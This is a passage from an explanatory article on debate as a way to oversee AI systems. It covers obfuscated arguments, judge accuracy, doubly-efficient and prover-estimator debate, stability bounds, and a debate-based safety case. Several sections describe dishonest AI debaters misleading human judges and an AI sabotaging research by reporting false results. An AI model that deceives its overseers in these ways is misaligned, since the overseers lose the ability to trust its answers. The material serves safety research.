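| 60% | 0.004% | 1.2% |
| 70% | 0.08% | 8.5% |
| 80% | 1.2% | 35% |
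| 90% | 12% | 81% |

This gain compounds because it applies at every level. Raising accuracy from 50% to 60% makes a single attempt 38 times as likely to succeed at a depth of 20, and about 1,500 times as likely at a depth of 40. Higher accuracy also makes speed more useful. Someone who guesses at random needs twice as many attempts for each extra level, but someone who is right 90% of the time needs only about 11% more. Working ten times as fast therefore lets the more accurate person handle almost 22 more levels, instead of three or four. Success still becomes unlikely in deep enough trees, since even at 90% accuracy a single attempt at a tree with 40 levels succeeds only 1.5% of the time.

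How far intelligence can raise p depends on the argument. In factoring, p stays close to 50% for any mind with limited computing power, however clever, unless someone discovers a fast way to factor large numbers. Nobody has proved that this is impossible. With such a method, p would rise to 100% for this kind of argument, and the AI debaters could use the method too.

Factoring may be an extreme case. A reply beneath *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* suggests that milder obfuscation is common, such as when a debater offers its best answer so far but knows that more work would find a better one. In most such cases an opponent with more computing power can win, and researchers could look for the problem by checking whether the verdict depends on which debater has more. Factoring is different because a partial search gives no clue to the factors. If most obfuscated arguments allow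 partial progress, p could often be well above 50%. In Barnes and Christiano's physics trees, though, people who understood the physics could not tell which early branch held the mistake.

A judge who guesses well may still add nothing, because the debaters choose the branches and, in the situation debate is designed for, know more than the judge. If the honest AI picks the right half 80% of the time, a judge who would pick it 70% of the time has little to contribute. An enhanced judge improves the search only by guessing better than the AI or noticing things the AI overlooks. The dishonest debater also tries to choose splits on which its opponent can do no better than chance. It can do this reliably against a copy of itself, but perhaps not against a judge who thinks differently.

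### Needing fewer steps

A judge with better concepts may be able to follow a much shorter argument. Experts have this advantage over laypeople, and AI systems may come to have it over experts. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* uses complexity theory to limit this difference in length. The extended Church–Turing thesis is a widely held conjecture that a simple theoretical computer can run any computation with at most a polynomial slowdown. If it is true, and both human judgement and AI reasoning are computations, then any AI argument with n steps can be rewritten as one that a human can judge, with a length of at most some fixed power of n.

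If that power is 3, an argument that takes the AI 1,000 steps takes the human a billion. If better concepts lower it to 2, the human needs only a million steps, a thousandth as many. For an argument that takes the AI 10,000 steps, the same improvement saves a factor of 10,000. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* mentions a power of 100 as a possibility. An AI argument of only two steps could then need about 10^30 human ones, and lowering the power to 99 would only halve that number, leaving far too many steps for anyone to follow.

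The same gain, from a power of 3 to a power of 2, removes a third of the tree's levels. A billion steps make a tree about thirty levels deep, and a million make one about twenty levels deep. A judge who can take in slightly larger steps gains much less. If the judge can settle a claim directly where an ordinary judge would need it split twice more, the tree loses its bottom two levels and becomes four times smaller, whatever its depth. To get the larger gain, the judge has to find shortcuts at every scale of the argument.

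Larger steps may also be harder to judge. Suppose each new step replaces ten old ones, but the judge is ten times as likely to misjudge it. An honest argument of 1,000 steps with an error rate of 0.1% per step becomes one of 100 steps with an error rate of 1%, and the chance of avoiding a false alarm stays at 37%. The new concept then saves time but doesn't make the verdict more reliable. A concept supplied by an AI must also be justified itself, since it could contain the flaw. That extra work may be worthwhile if the concept shortens many later arguments.

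Better concepts do not necessarily help anyone find the flaw in an obfuscated argument because, according to Barnes and Christiano, a dishonest debater can choose an argument whose structure has little to do with the concepts that make the question easy. Better concepts still help by making honest arguments shorter, which allows the judge to reject long ones.

### What a judge loses by refusing long arguments

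A judge who rejects every conjunctive argument too long to check in full can avoid being deceived by obfuscated arguments. The debate rules of Brown-Cohen and colleagues similarly reject arguments that depend too delicately on their subclaims. Both approaches also reject honest debaters whose only available arguments are long or delicate. For example, people overseeing AI research might have to give up a safe training method because no argument for its safety was short enough to check.

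For a judge who follows this policy, the best measure of the benefit of greater ability is the length of the longest honest argument they can accept. A judge with time for 1,000 checks can accept a conjunctive argument of 1,000 steps. A judge ten times as fast has time to check 10,000 steps, but must also make fewer mistakes to accept an argument that long. With an error rate of 0.1% per step, the chance of checking 10,000 true steps without a false alarm is about 0.005%, compared with 37% for 1,000. A judge who is both ten times as fast and ten times as accurate can therefore accept arguments only ten times as long.

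The value of better concepts is clearer when arguments are measured in AI steps rather than human steps. Suppose a large team of judges can check a million steps, and an argument of n steps for the AI takes n³ steps for humans. The team can then accept arguments of up to 100 steps from the honest AI. If the team works ten times as fast, this limit roughly doubles, to about 215 steps. If better concepts instead reduce n³ to n², the limit rises tenfold, to 1,000 steps. The difference would be greater with a larger team.

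### Knowing that someone would have found the flaw

A judge can sometimes accept a long argument without checking much of it. Suppose half of all arguments of a certain type contain a flaw, and an opponent who looks for one finds it, if it exists, with probability r. If the opponent searches and finds nothing, the argument is sound with probability

1 / (2 − r).

The judge can be 91% confident in the argument when r is 90%, and 99% confident when r is 99%. When r is close to zero, as it is for a search for the factors of RSA-2048, a failed search gives the judge almost no evidence, and the odds stay about even. Length affects the result only through r, so an argument of a million steps can deserve more trust than one of a thousand if its mistakes are easier to find.

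A more capable judge could make a large difference here without being any better at finding the flaw. In the factoring example, a judge reaches the right verdict while p is still 50% if they know enough mathematics to see that r is high for the primality proof and close to zero for the search for factors.

The same reasoning solves the impatient judge's problem in Kovařík and Carey's example. That judge ignores the debaters' reasons for choosing which facts to reveal. But both debaters know all the facts, and the one who denies that all twenty are "yes" could win immediately by revealing a single "no". If that debater reveals irrelevant facts instead, a judge who considers its motives can infer that all twenty are "yes". Ten facts are then more than enough for the judge, even if the list has a thousand. This inference doesn't carry over to obfuscated arguments, because there the debaters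 don't know where a "no" would be.

The judge therefore has to estimate r. People who have watched many arguments of the same type succeed and fail may estimate it well, but honest debaters in Barnes and Christiano's experiments struggled to convey this kind of experience. Researchers could also plant errors in sound arguments and count how many the debaters find. Either estimate can be wrong if the dishonest debater picks an argument unlike those the judge has seen, or one whose flaw is much harder to find than the planted ones. A judge who thinks r is 99% when it is actually close to zero will be 99% sure of an argument that is as likely to be flawed as sound.

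## Can different debate rules stop obfuscated arguments from winning?

An obfuscated argument works because the dishonest debater can leave most of it unwritten. *Doubly-efficient debate* removes this option by requiring the debater to write out the whole argument before the opponent replies.

### Writing out every step

Under the rules Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed for doubly-efficient debate, one debater writes a complete transcript of its reasoning, in steps small enough for a human to check. The opponent points to a step it says is wrong. The judge reads that step and the earlier ones it relies on, and the verdict depends only on whether the step is correct.

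If the conclusion is false, at least one step in the transcript is wrong, and an honest opponent can find it by going through the steps once. The method assumes that the debaters can predict how people would judge each step, so the search takes no human time. For a transcript of T steps, an honest debater's work grows roughly in proportion to T log T, while the number of questions for the judge does not grow with T. The honest debater wins even against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

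In the factoring example, a debater who says that RSA-2048 has no factors would have to write out a test of every possible divisor up to its square root, about 10^308 of them. The debater could not instead claim that a large interval contains no factor, because a human cannot check that in one step.

People sometimes disagree about whether a step is correct, so a second version of the rules uses probabilities. In one of the paper's examples, an AI reviews the research on whether caffeine helps college students learn. It leaves out a study and estimates that three quarters of people would find a clear flaw in that study's methods. If the opponent disputes the estimate, human raters look at the study, and the AI wins if the share who see a clear flaw is close enough to three quarters.

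This version works well only for stable arguments. Whether a survey received an odd or even number of "yes" answers is not a stable conclusion, because one wrong answer reverses it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use a number K to measure how much errors matter. If no estimate is off by more than δ, the probability of the final answer shifts by less than Kδ. The number of human judgements needed grows with K² and can be large even when K is small. With K = 1, the constants in the published proof require about 20 million judgements of the disputed step. Proofs of this kind rarely aim for the smallest possible constants, so a practical version might need far fewer.

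The main drawback is the length of the transcript. In the code review example, the coder would have to explain how and why every part of the program works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance. When an AI relies on a rule of thumb it learned in training, *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* raises the possibility that a version of its argument that people could check would be about as long as the whole training dataset.

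Explaining only the disputed step of an argument shortens a debate but leaves it open to obfuscated arguments. Suppose an AI's argument has 1,000 steps, and each would take 1,000 steps to explain to a human. The full transcript has a million steps, but a debater who explains only the disputed one writes 2,000. The opponent then has to choose which of the 1,000 steps to dispute while they are still in the AI's own terms, and a dishonest debater can fill them with claims that neither side can settle. Doubly-efficient debate therefore stops obfuscated arguments only where the honest argument is short enough to write out in full. Barnes and Christiano reached the same limit in 2020, when they concluded that debate could be trusted essentially only for the complexity class MA.

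### Asking questions with known answers

Researchers can plant errors in sound arguments to estimate how often debaters find flaws. In *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (June 2024), Jonah Brown-Cohen proposed building a similar test into the debate itself. When a debater claims to know the answers to a set of hard subclaims, the opponent creates a similar problem whose answer it secretly knows. The opponent then gives this *trapdoor* problem to a copy of the debater that has not seen the debate.

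The test works on factoring. The opponent picks two large primes, multiplies them, and asks the copy whether the product has a factor in an interval that contains one of the primes. If the copy says there is no factor there, as confidently as the dishonest debater did about RSA-2048, the opponent can move the debate to the new number. The opponent already has the prime, so it picks the correct half of the interval at every split, until the judge only has to check one division.

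For this to work in general, the opponent must be able to create a hard problem along with its answer, and the copy must be unable to tell that problem from those in real debates. If the opponent chose its primes in some unusual way, the copy might notice and truthfully say that it did not know.

Brown-Cohen also found a problem for which nobody can create trapdoors. A cryptographic hash function turns any text into a string of bits that looks random, and the only known way to find a text with a particular kind of output is to try one text after another. In a proof-of-work puzzle, the solver receives a random string and has to find an addition to it that produces a rare kind of output, for example one that starts with a hundred zeros. That takes about 10^30 attempts on average. An opponent who wants to plant such a puzzle has to know a solution, which is as hard for the opponent to find as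 for anyone else.

Trapdoors become easy again if the puzzle is changed slightly so that the required output can be any string. The opponent can then choose the addition first, compute the output, and set that output as the target. Someone who sees only the target cannot tell that it was not drawn at random. Brown-Cohen suggested that the opponent needs this freedom to choose the output, which also lets people construct some other hard puzzles around a solution they have already chosen.

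He then looked for a condition that would guarantee trapdoors. One candidate was a rule that whenever a type of problem can come up in a debate, its opposite can too. The opponent could then pick a problem and a proposed solution at random, and if the solution failed, pose the opposite problem, which that solution would solve. But this requires too much of the debaters. A computer can easily find a short route between two points in a network, but no efficient method is known for the opposite problem of finding a long route that never visits the same point twice.

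A simpler objection, from a reader, was that the copy could answer "I don't know" to every trapdoor problem. Under the proposed rules, the opponent would then have to go back to picking a step in the original argument. The reply was that always claiming ignorance about similar problems should count as evidence against the debater, but that this would require a proof that the problems are about equally hard. Nobody knew how to state the required similarity in a useful way. According to the reply, a different protocol with better properties was coming soon.

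### Making the dishonest debater find the error

That was probably *prover-estimator debate*. *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) outlines it, and the revised paper by Brown-Cohen and colleagues (July 2026) gives the current version. One debater, the *prover*, answers the question and argues for the answer. The other, the *estimator*, only says how likely the prover's claims are to be true.

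1. The prover answers a yes-or-no question, and the estimator gives the probability that the answer is yes.
2. The prover splits its claim into q subclaims.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on one another.
4. The prover picks a subclaim and says whether the estimator's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
5. The debate moves to that subclaim, and steps 2 to 4 repeat until the judge can check the chosen claim directly.

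Under the older rules, the honest opponent had to choose the branch. Under these rules, the prover chooses it, and can gain only by showing that the estimator is wrong in a particular direction. An honest estimator can say that the flaw might be anywhere, so it doesn't have to know where the flaw is.

Code review illustrates the difference. Finding a bug by reading code is hard, but a reviewer can often tell where bugs are likely and ask for tests. If a programmer has put an entire task into one giant function, it probably has bugs, and the programmer may not know where. The reviewer can give every part a low probability of working, and the programmer cannot show that any of those estimates is unreasonable.

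The scoring compares each probability p with an outcome z, which is 1 if the claim turns out true and 0 if it does not. At the bottom of the tree, z is the judge's ruling. Higher up, a computer draws "true" or "false" for each new subclaim at random, using the estimator's own probabilities, and works out whether those answers would make the claim true. With k levels still to go, the prover receives

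(z − p) / ρ^k

if it said that p was too low, the negative of this if it said that p was too high, and nothing if it said that p was about right. The estimator loses whatever the prover gains. The number ρ measures how sensitive the argument is to errors, and the trainer sets it in advance. When ρ is greater than 1, more is at stake at each level down.

The comparisons higher up catch estimators who contradict themselves. Suppose an estimator gives a claim a 90% chance of being true, then gives the claim's subclaims probabilities that imply only a 20% chance. A prover who said 90% was too high gains 0.7 on average, before the division by ρ^k.

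### One false subclaim among ten

Suppose a false claim rests on ten subclaims that the judge can check. Exactly one subclaim is false, and neither debater has any idea which. Under the older rules, the honest debater picks one to challenge, and nine times in ten it picks a true one and loses.

In prover-estimator debate, the estimator says that exactly one of the q subclaims is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. With q = 10, each subclaim has a 10% chance of being false. The prover can pick any subclaim and say that 90% is too low an estimate of its truth. The prover gains 0.1 the nine times in ten that the judge finds the subclaim true and loses 0.9 the one time in ten that the judge finds it false, so on average it gains nothing. A prover who knew which subclaim was false could say that 90% was too high for that one and gain 0.9 every time, but in an obfuscated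 argument the prover does not know which one is false.

The estimator has to specify how the subclaims depend on one another. If it gave each an independent 90% chance of being true, all ten would be true about 35% of the time, which contradicts its estimate that the main claim is false. Barnes and Christiano's scoring rule included a similar adjustment.

If the prover splits its chosen subclaim into ten more, the estimator gives each of those a 1% chance of being false. At the bottom of the example tree, where each claim splits into two subclaims for twenty levels, the estimator gives each step a 99.9999% chance of being true. The judge will almost certainly find that the step it checks holds. Under the older rules, that finding would have won the debate for the dishonest side, but here the estimator loses almost nothing because it predicted the finding.

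The same approach handles the search for the factors of RSA-2048. When the prover claims that there is no factor on either side of X, the estimator gives each of the two claims about an even chance of being the false one, without having to identify which side has a factor.

### Arguments that survive small errors

An estimator can also be dishonest. It might make a true claim look false by giving a slightly low probability to each of many true subclaims, so that each estimate looks reasonable on its own. Whether this works depends on how quickly the small errors add up.

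Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure this with the sensitivity ρ. Suppose each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, and the errors may coincide or avoid one another in whatever way does the most damage. A claim is *ρ-stable* if, for every ε,

P(the conclusion changes) ≤ ρ · ε.

Their example is a claim that most published studies find a certain drug effective, when two thirds of them do. With eighteen studies, twelve are in favour. If three of the twelve turn out to have critical flaws and count against the drug, the studies split nine to nine and the majority is gone. The least conspicuous way to do this is to pick the three at random, which gives each of the twelve a 1/4 chance of being overturned. An error of 1/4 per study then removes the majority with probability 1, so ρ = 4.

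A claim that needs all q of its subclaims to be true has a sensitivity of q. For example, if a claim needs ten subclaims, each with a 5% chance of being wrong, and no two are ever wrong together, the claim is wrong half the time. A claim with q subclaims can't have a sensitivity above q, because it can change only if at least one subclaim does.

Stability helps an honest prover because it limits how well an estimator can hide a false estimate. If the estimator's probability for a claim is wrong, then either its probabilities for the subclaims are inconsistent with it, or at least one of them is off by 1/ρ as much. At each level, the prover moves to the subclaim with the worst estimate. The error may shrink by a factor of ρ each time, but the stakes grow by the same factor, so the prover gains more at the end than the estimator could have saved at earlier levels.

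The table applies this to a tree of depth 12 with three subclaims under each claim. The tree has 531,441 steps, all of them true in this example. The last column uses Brown-Cohen and colleagues' estimate that training starts to get a useful signal after about ρ^d debates.

| Each claim holds if | ρ | Honest prover's payoff is at least | Debates before training gets a useful signal |
|---|---|---|---|
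| all three subclaims hold | 3 | 0.0000006 | about 530,000 |
| any two hold | 1.5 | 0.005 | about 130 |
| any one holds | 1 | 1 | about 1 |

In the first row, training would take about as many debates as the tree has steps. In the second row, the prover has three lines of evidence for every claim, any two of which are enough, and needs only about 130 debates.

Few arguments have that much spare evidence at every level. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that a prover with enough independent evidence can make an unstable argument stable, using a voting method that John von Neumann devised for building reliable machines from unreliable parts. But the rules do not check that the evidence is independent. If eighteen studies all relied on the same faulty dataset, the twelve in favour would look like a solid majority, but that one fault could overturn all twelve. It is therefore safe to rely on an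 argument stabilised by voting only if someone has established by other means that the evidence is independent. Brown-Cohen and Irving ask whether a human judge could reliably do this even for three pieces of evidence.

### What the theorem guarantees

The main theorem has a half for each honest debater. Completeness concerns an honest prover. If the prover knows the right answer to every subclaim it might have to defend, and the argument is ρ-stable throughout, then against any estimator, however powerful,

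average payoff to the prover ≥ 1 / ρ^(d+1).

If either condition fails for some share of questions, the guarantee covers the rest.

Soundness concerns an honest estimator. For every prover, there is an estimator that ensures

average payoff to the prover ≤ P(the prover answers correctly) / ρ^(d+1) + η.

The average is over all the questions, and the trainer can make the margin η as small as they like, though a smaller η involves a tradeoff. This half does not require stability, and it holds even when the prover chooses subclaims that nobody can settle. A prover who always answers wrongly has an expected reward of at most η, while an honest prover with a stable argument gets at least 1/ρ^(d+1). The honest prover therefore gets more reward when η is much smaller than 1/ρ^(d+1).

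The theorem also limits the estimator's cost. It needs at most about

q · 2^(3q) · n · d² / η²

operations, up to a constant factor, where n is the length of the question and any operation may consult the prover's own strategy. The exponential part comes from the estimator's having to give a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims, and with q subclaims there are 2^q combinations. Each extra subclaim multiplies the cost by roughly eight. The factor q · 2^(3q) is 128 for a width of 2 and 1,536 for a width of 3, but about 10.7 billion for a width of 10. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore treat q as a small fixed number.

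This complicates the example of the drug studies, because a vote among many studies is stable but wide. At a width of 18, the same factor is about 3 × 10^17. Narrower trees require less computation, but a small margin η requires more. In the second row of the table, the honest prover's payoff is about 0.005. If η is a tenth of that, the formula gives nearly a trillion operations for each unit of question length, far more than it would take to check all 531,441 steps. The formula gives only an upper limit, and a trained estimator might need much less. It is also more useful for showing how computation grows than for estimating how much a particular debate would need. For very deep trees, the limit grows more slowly than the number of steps as long as ρ² is less than q.

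A judge who can settle larger claims would reduce these problems, because the tree would have fewer levels. With ρ = 4, removing two levels raises the honest prover's guaranteed payoff sixteenfold and, if η scales with the payoff, cuts the computation the estimator needs by a factor of at least 256.

The proof that a good estimator exists starts with an estimator that treats every combination of answers as equally likely. If the prover can find a pattern that distinguishes its estimates from the truth, the estimates shift slightly in the direction that removes the pattern. Each correction brings the estimates measurably closer to the truth, so only a limited number are possible. Once no more corrections are possible, the prover cannot tell the estimates from the truth and cannot gain by challenging them.

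Nobody could build an estimator this way, because each correction requires knowing the truth. The proof shows that a small enough estimator exists but gives no practical way to find it, so training would have to find it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating the estimator several times for each update to the prover, so that the prover always faces an opponent that has adapted to it. The theorem implies that the prover answers nearly all questions correctly if training reaches the right kind of equilibrium, but it does not guarantee a correct verdict in any particular debate.

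The formulas above are from the July 2026 revision, which corrects an error in the main theorem of the first preprint, from June 2025. The idea of stability also seems to have become less strict. In their 2025 outline, Brown-Cohen and Irving gave the example of an argument in which 90% confidence in each subclaim should produce about 95% confidence in the main claim. The revised definition allows errors to grow from one level to the next, but the honest prover's payoff shrinks as they grow.

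The estimator's guarantee also assumes that the estimator has the prover's knowledge. A reader commenting on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post asked what happens if the prover can identify the flaw and the estimator cannot. Irving replied that the two should be the same or similar models, and that the estimator should have access to the prover's reasoning or context. A stronger or very different prover could use arguments that the estimator could not defend against. In the example with ten subclaims, such a prover would collect 0.9 every time.

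### Barnes's objection

Barnes praised the mathematics but did not think the result should change many minds about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. In the comments on the 2025 post, she wrote that the protocol did not solve the examples she and Christiano had first used to describe the problem. She had always seen the problem as one of completeness, because a judge who ignores every suspicious argument is safe but also ignores honest ones. She also called the paper's title, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, "a bit misleading", but the revised version has kept it.

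In the example tree, suppose an honest prover has an argument with a million steps, all true and all necessary. A dishonest estimator says that exactly one step is false and that it could be any of them. The honest prover says at each level that the estimate is too low. In the last round, the judge confirms the step, and the prover gains about a millionth of a point. Now suppose that one step really is false and the estimator is honest. The dishonest prover makes the same moves and usually gains the same millionth of a point. About once in a million debates, it reaches the false step and loses almost a full point.

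The averages differ, as the theorem implies, but it would take around a million debates to detect the difference. If the trainer has set ρ for more stable arguments, the honest prover's payoff falls far below what the trainer expects from a correct argument, and the argument in effect loses. The new rules therefore do no better on a long conjunctive argument than checking every step. This agrees with Li and colleagues' finding that a tree of this kind leaves little room for improvement.

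Brown-Cohen and Irving answer that stability "is required for usefulness, but not for safety". If an honest prover has only an unstable argument, the protocol may not reward it, but a dishonest prover still gains nothing by lying. They say they have not settled whether most questions have stable arguments. Irving agreed with Barnes's assessment and wanted more experiments to find out.

Jacob Pfau, a colleague of Irving's at the UK AI Security Institute, thought the result should matter more to people who had not already seen the problem as one of completeness. He also argued that debate may not have to solve the whole problem alone. Language models trained on questions with checkable answers already seem to do reasonably well on questions whose answers are harder to check, and debate might only have to make them more reliable. For him the practical question was how many resources that would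 take.

Pfau suggested testing how often stable arguments exist by having debaters argue over whether a textbook uses one theorem to prove another. The debaters can see the proof but the judge can't, and a dishonest debater can offer a different proof that is also correct. So the debaters have to argue about which proof is more natural or clear, and Pfau could not say what independent evidence for that would look like. An AI doing alignment research would often give advice about which experiment to run next, which has the same problem.

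Barnes saw two ways the problem might be overcome. First, obfuscated arguments might be rare in practice, either because they are hard to construct for most questions or because debaters usually have a short, stable argument for what they know. She thought the honest debaters in her experiments might have done better with more independent lines of evidence. Second, a protocol might be able to recognise when the debaters would easily find a flaw if there were one. Such a protocol would accept a primality proof, but not a failed search for factors, as evidence that a number is prime. Prover-estimator debate doesn't use this distinction, so it discounts a long honest proof even when the debaters have good reason to trust it.

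Barnes largely agrees with Brown-Cohen and colleagues on the facts. Under their protocol, a prover that knows no more than the estimator gains nothing by making an obfuscated argument, which the older rules could not ensure. How much this helps people who have to act on the answers depends on how many of their questions have stable arguments. Brown-Cohen and colleagues hope that unstable arguments belong mostly to mathematics, where software can check proofs, and that empirical questions mostly have stable ones. They have not shown this, and a safety argument for an AI system may well combine both kinds of argument.

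### A safety case that depends on the new rules

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines one for an AI that does research inside an AI company. The AI works for perhaps twelve hours at a time in a data centre with no outside connection, then returns something like a research paper. The main worry is that it might sabotage the research, for example by reporting false results.

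The sketch rests on four claims: (1) training has taught the AI to play the debate game well, (2) playing it well means giving correct answers nearly all the time, (3) the AI stays that accurate in use because training continues, and (4) the remaining errors are too few to cause serious harm. Prover-estimator debate supports the second claim, although Buhl and colleagues would accept any protocol with the same properties. They wrote the sketch shortly before prover-estimator debate was published and said only that they believed the protocol avoided obfuscated arguments.

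The argument for the second claim uses a hypothetical debate, too large to run in practice, that expands the entire argument tree and has a simulated human judge rule on every branch. It holds that a real debate, which follows one branch, gives nearly the same answer as the full tree would, and that the full tree would nearly always be right. The first part fails for an obfuscated argument, because the full tree would expose a flaw that the single branch does not reveal.

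The sketch also needs stability, because "nearly the same" is good enough only if small changes in the probabilities do not change the conclusion. Buhl and colleagues did not know how to support the claim of stability and left the space for its evidence blank. They also note that prover-estimator debate has no cross-examination to stop a prover from defining a term differently in different subclaims.

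The sketch assumes that the judges' random mistakes cancel out over many debates. Systematic mistakes, which push the same way each time, do not cancel, so the sketch has to assume a limit on their size. In training, a model imitates the judges, so the sketch also needs a limit on how far the model's judgements differ from theirs. Researchers could measure human errors by running trial debates in mathematics, where the right answers are known, but people might make different errors on questions whose answers nobody can look up. It is also unclear how small the errors would have to be. Buhl and colleagues expect that getting good human input will be one of the hardest parts of the case.

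A commenter on the 2025 post imagined judges who always rate claims with a negative tone as improbable. The prover writes the subclaims and chooses which to pursue, so it could lead the debate to a step where this bias makes the judge rule wrongly. An honest estimator would then lose points for giving the correct estimate. If it predicted the biased ruling instead, it would lose points for contradicting its earlier estimates. Irving agreed that such a bias can defeat the method before the debate rules come into play, because even a full expansion of the tree would give wrong answers.

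Buhl and colleagues hope that moral and emotional biases are weaker in AI research than elsewhere, though they still expect errors of reasoning. They call their overall argument "not strong with current techniques", partly because nobody yet knows how to ensure that a model in training isn't deliberately avoiding strategies that would earn more reward. Irving named a bias that applies directly to their example: people like to believe that a new safety scheme will work. This is relevant because many organisations plan to use methods like debate to supervise automated safety research.

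## Is there a limit that no debate rules can beat, and does it depend on the judge?

Prover-estimator debate works for stable arguments but not for fragile ones. In 2026 Li and colleagues published simpler rules that cover the same stable arguments. They also proved that no other rules can check those arguments with much less work if the only way to learn how the judge would rule is to ask. This limit holds for judges of any ability, but the amount of work required depends on how large a claim the judge can settle directly.

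### Choosing subclaims at random

Under the new rules, one debater, the defender, answers a question, splits the answer into q subclaims and says which of them are true. The debaters have agreed in advance on a rule for combining subclaims, such as "all of them must be true" or "most of them must be true". If the defender's judgments about the subclaims do not lead to its answer under this rule, the defender loses at once.

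The opponent then works out how easily errors in the subclaims could overturn the conclusion. If the argument is too sensitive to errors, the opponent shows this and wins. Otherwise it picks one subclaim at random, and the debate moves to that subclaim. After d rounds the judge rules on a single step, and the defender wins if its answer matches the ruling.

Li and colleagues imagine an AI that does social science research and claims that a modelling assumption is justified because most published papers support it. Each subclaim is that one paper is correct and supports the assumption. Suppose there are 99 papers and the defender claims that 66 of them support it. If most papers do not support the assumption, at most 49 do, so at least 17 of the 66 subclaims are false. An opponent who picks one of the 66 at random has a more than one in four chance of picking a false one, even without knowing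 anything about the papers.

Now suppose the defender says that 50 of the 99 papers support the assumption. One false subclaim among the 50 is enough to make the conclusion wrong, so the opponent's chance may be only one in 50.

The sensitivity ρ from prover-estimator debate captures this difference. It is close to 4 for the claim backed by two thirds of the papers and 50 for the claim backed by 50 of 99. Li and colleagues show that it equals *fractional block sensitivity*, a quantity that computer scientists use to study how many questions it takes to check an untrusted proof. To calculate it, give each subclaim i a weight tᵢ of zero or more, so that every set of errors capable of overturning the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. Then

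ρ = the smallest possible value of t₁ + t₂ + … + t_q.

With 66 supporting papers, it takes 17 errors to overturn the conclusion, so each of the 66 gets a weight of 1/17 and ρ is 66/17, or about 3.9. The opponent picks subclaim i with probability tᵢ/ρ. If the conclusion is false, the false subclaims together weigh at least 1, so the opponent picks one of them with probability at least 1/ρ.

The weights can be uneven. Suppose a claim holds if a dataset is sound and at least two of three analyses of it are right. The dataset gets a weight of 1 and each analysis gets 1/2, so ρ is 2.5. The opponent picks the dataset 40% of the time and each analysis 20%, so it has at least a 40% chance of finding an error whichever way the argument fails. If it picked all four equally often, it would find a bad dataset only 25% of the time.

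In an obfuscated argument nobody can say which subclaim is false, but this opponent never has to. It only has to understand how the subclaims combine. If the defender's answer is wrong, the opponent reaches a false step with a probability of at least

1 / ρ^d.

With ρ = 4 and d = 5, that chance is one in 1,024. An honest defender who can answer every subclaim never loses, so the trainer can repeat the debate and reject the answer after a single loss. The number of debates needed to make the chance of missing a wrong answer negligible is about ρ^d multiplied by the logarithm of the question's length. In this example, about 4,700 debates give a 99% chance of catching a wrong answer, whereas the full tree has about 9.5 billion steps if every claim has 99 subclaims.

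### What improves on prover-estimator debate

The guarantee now applies to every question separately, whereas prover-estimator debate gives a guarantee only on average over many questions, and under demanding conditions. With ρ = 4 and d = 5, Brown-Cohen and colleagues' theorem about training guarantees at least 95% correct answers if two conditions each hold on all but about one question in 400,000: the prover knows the answer to every subclaim, and the argument is stable.

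Honesty is also a *dominant strategy* under the new rules, meaning it is each debater's best choice whatever the other does. In prover-estimator debate, by contrast, a good strategy for the estimator depends on the prover it faces. Li and colleagues expect training to be more stable under the new rules, but they report no experiments.

The new opponent's job is also much simpler. In a tree of depth 12 where each claim needs any two of its three subclaims, running about 600 debates catches a wrong answer 99% of the time. For the same tree, the formula for prover-estimator debate allows the estimator nearly a trillion operations per unit of question length.

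However, the class of problems is exactly the same. An honest defender whose only argument is fragile loses as soon as the opponent points out the fragility, so Barnes's objection to prover-estimator debate applies here too. People must also be able to see that the combining rule is valid. In the example, they must agree that support from most papers establishes the claim. The rules may exclude a correct way of splitting a claim because its correctness is too hard to verify.

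### Why other rules cannot do much better

To prove their limit, Li and colleagues made checking as easy as they could. They treated the judge and an honest opponent as a single searcher who sees the whole argument tree, can talk freely with the defender, and chooses each question based on earlier answers. The searcher can ask for m rulings on steps at the bottom of the tree.

Suppose the conclusion is true according to judge A, and every split in the tree has a sensitivity of at least ρ. The theorem says that, for any such searcher, there is a possible judge B whose rulings make the conclusion false, although the searcher can hardly tell the two apart:

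|P(searcher accepts with judge A) − P(searcher accepts with judge B)| ≤ m / ρ^d.

A searcher who reaches the right verdict with probability 1 − ε in both cases therefore needs

m ≥ (1 − 2ε) ρ^d.

With ρ = 4, d = 5 and 99% reliability, the limit is about 1,000 rulings. Random sampling needs about 4,700, so better rules could reduce the number of rulings by at most a factor of five.

The proof constructs judge B using the probability that the searcher asks judge A about each step. At the top of the tree, various sets of subclaims would overturn the conclusion if their answers changed. When the sensitivity is ρ, at least one of these sets receives at most 1/ρ of the searcher's questions. The same is true inside each subclaim in that set, and so on down the tree, so after d levels there is a set of steps that could overturn the conclusion but receives at most 1/ρ^d of the questions. Judge B gives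 the opposite ruling on those steps and agrees with judge A about everything else. The searcher cannot distinguish the two judges unless it asks about one of those steps.

The theorem assumes that the bottom steps are all different questions. If a claim rested on a thousand copies of one question, a single ruling would settle it. The theorem also applies only to checking a particular argument tree, and there may be a better argument for the same conclusion, such as a primality test instead of a search for factors.

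The limit counts the opponent's questions as well as the judge's, including any the opponent asks a model of the judge. A human may still have very little to do, as in doubly-efficient debate. If the debaters have unlimited computing power, the judge needs to read only a logarithmic number of bits. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also proved that the judge cannot read fewer, up to a constant factor, when the answer depends on every bit of the question. The much larger figure of ρ^d therefore arises because the debaters' computing power is limited, and a judge who read faster would not remove it.

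For a conjunctive argument, ρ equals q, so random sampling takes as much work as searching the whole tree. The same is true of the most obvious way to split up a long proof. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe a tree in which the defender claims that each half of a proof is correct, then splits each half in two, and so on down to single steps. For a proof of T steps, the depth d is log₂ T and the sensitivity ρ is 2, so ρ^d equals T. Sampling saves work only if the defender can find a less sensitive argument.

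### What a more capable judge changes

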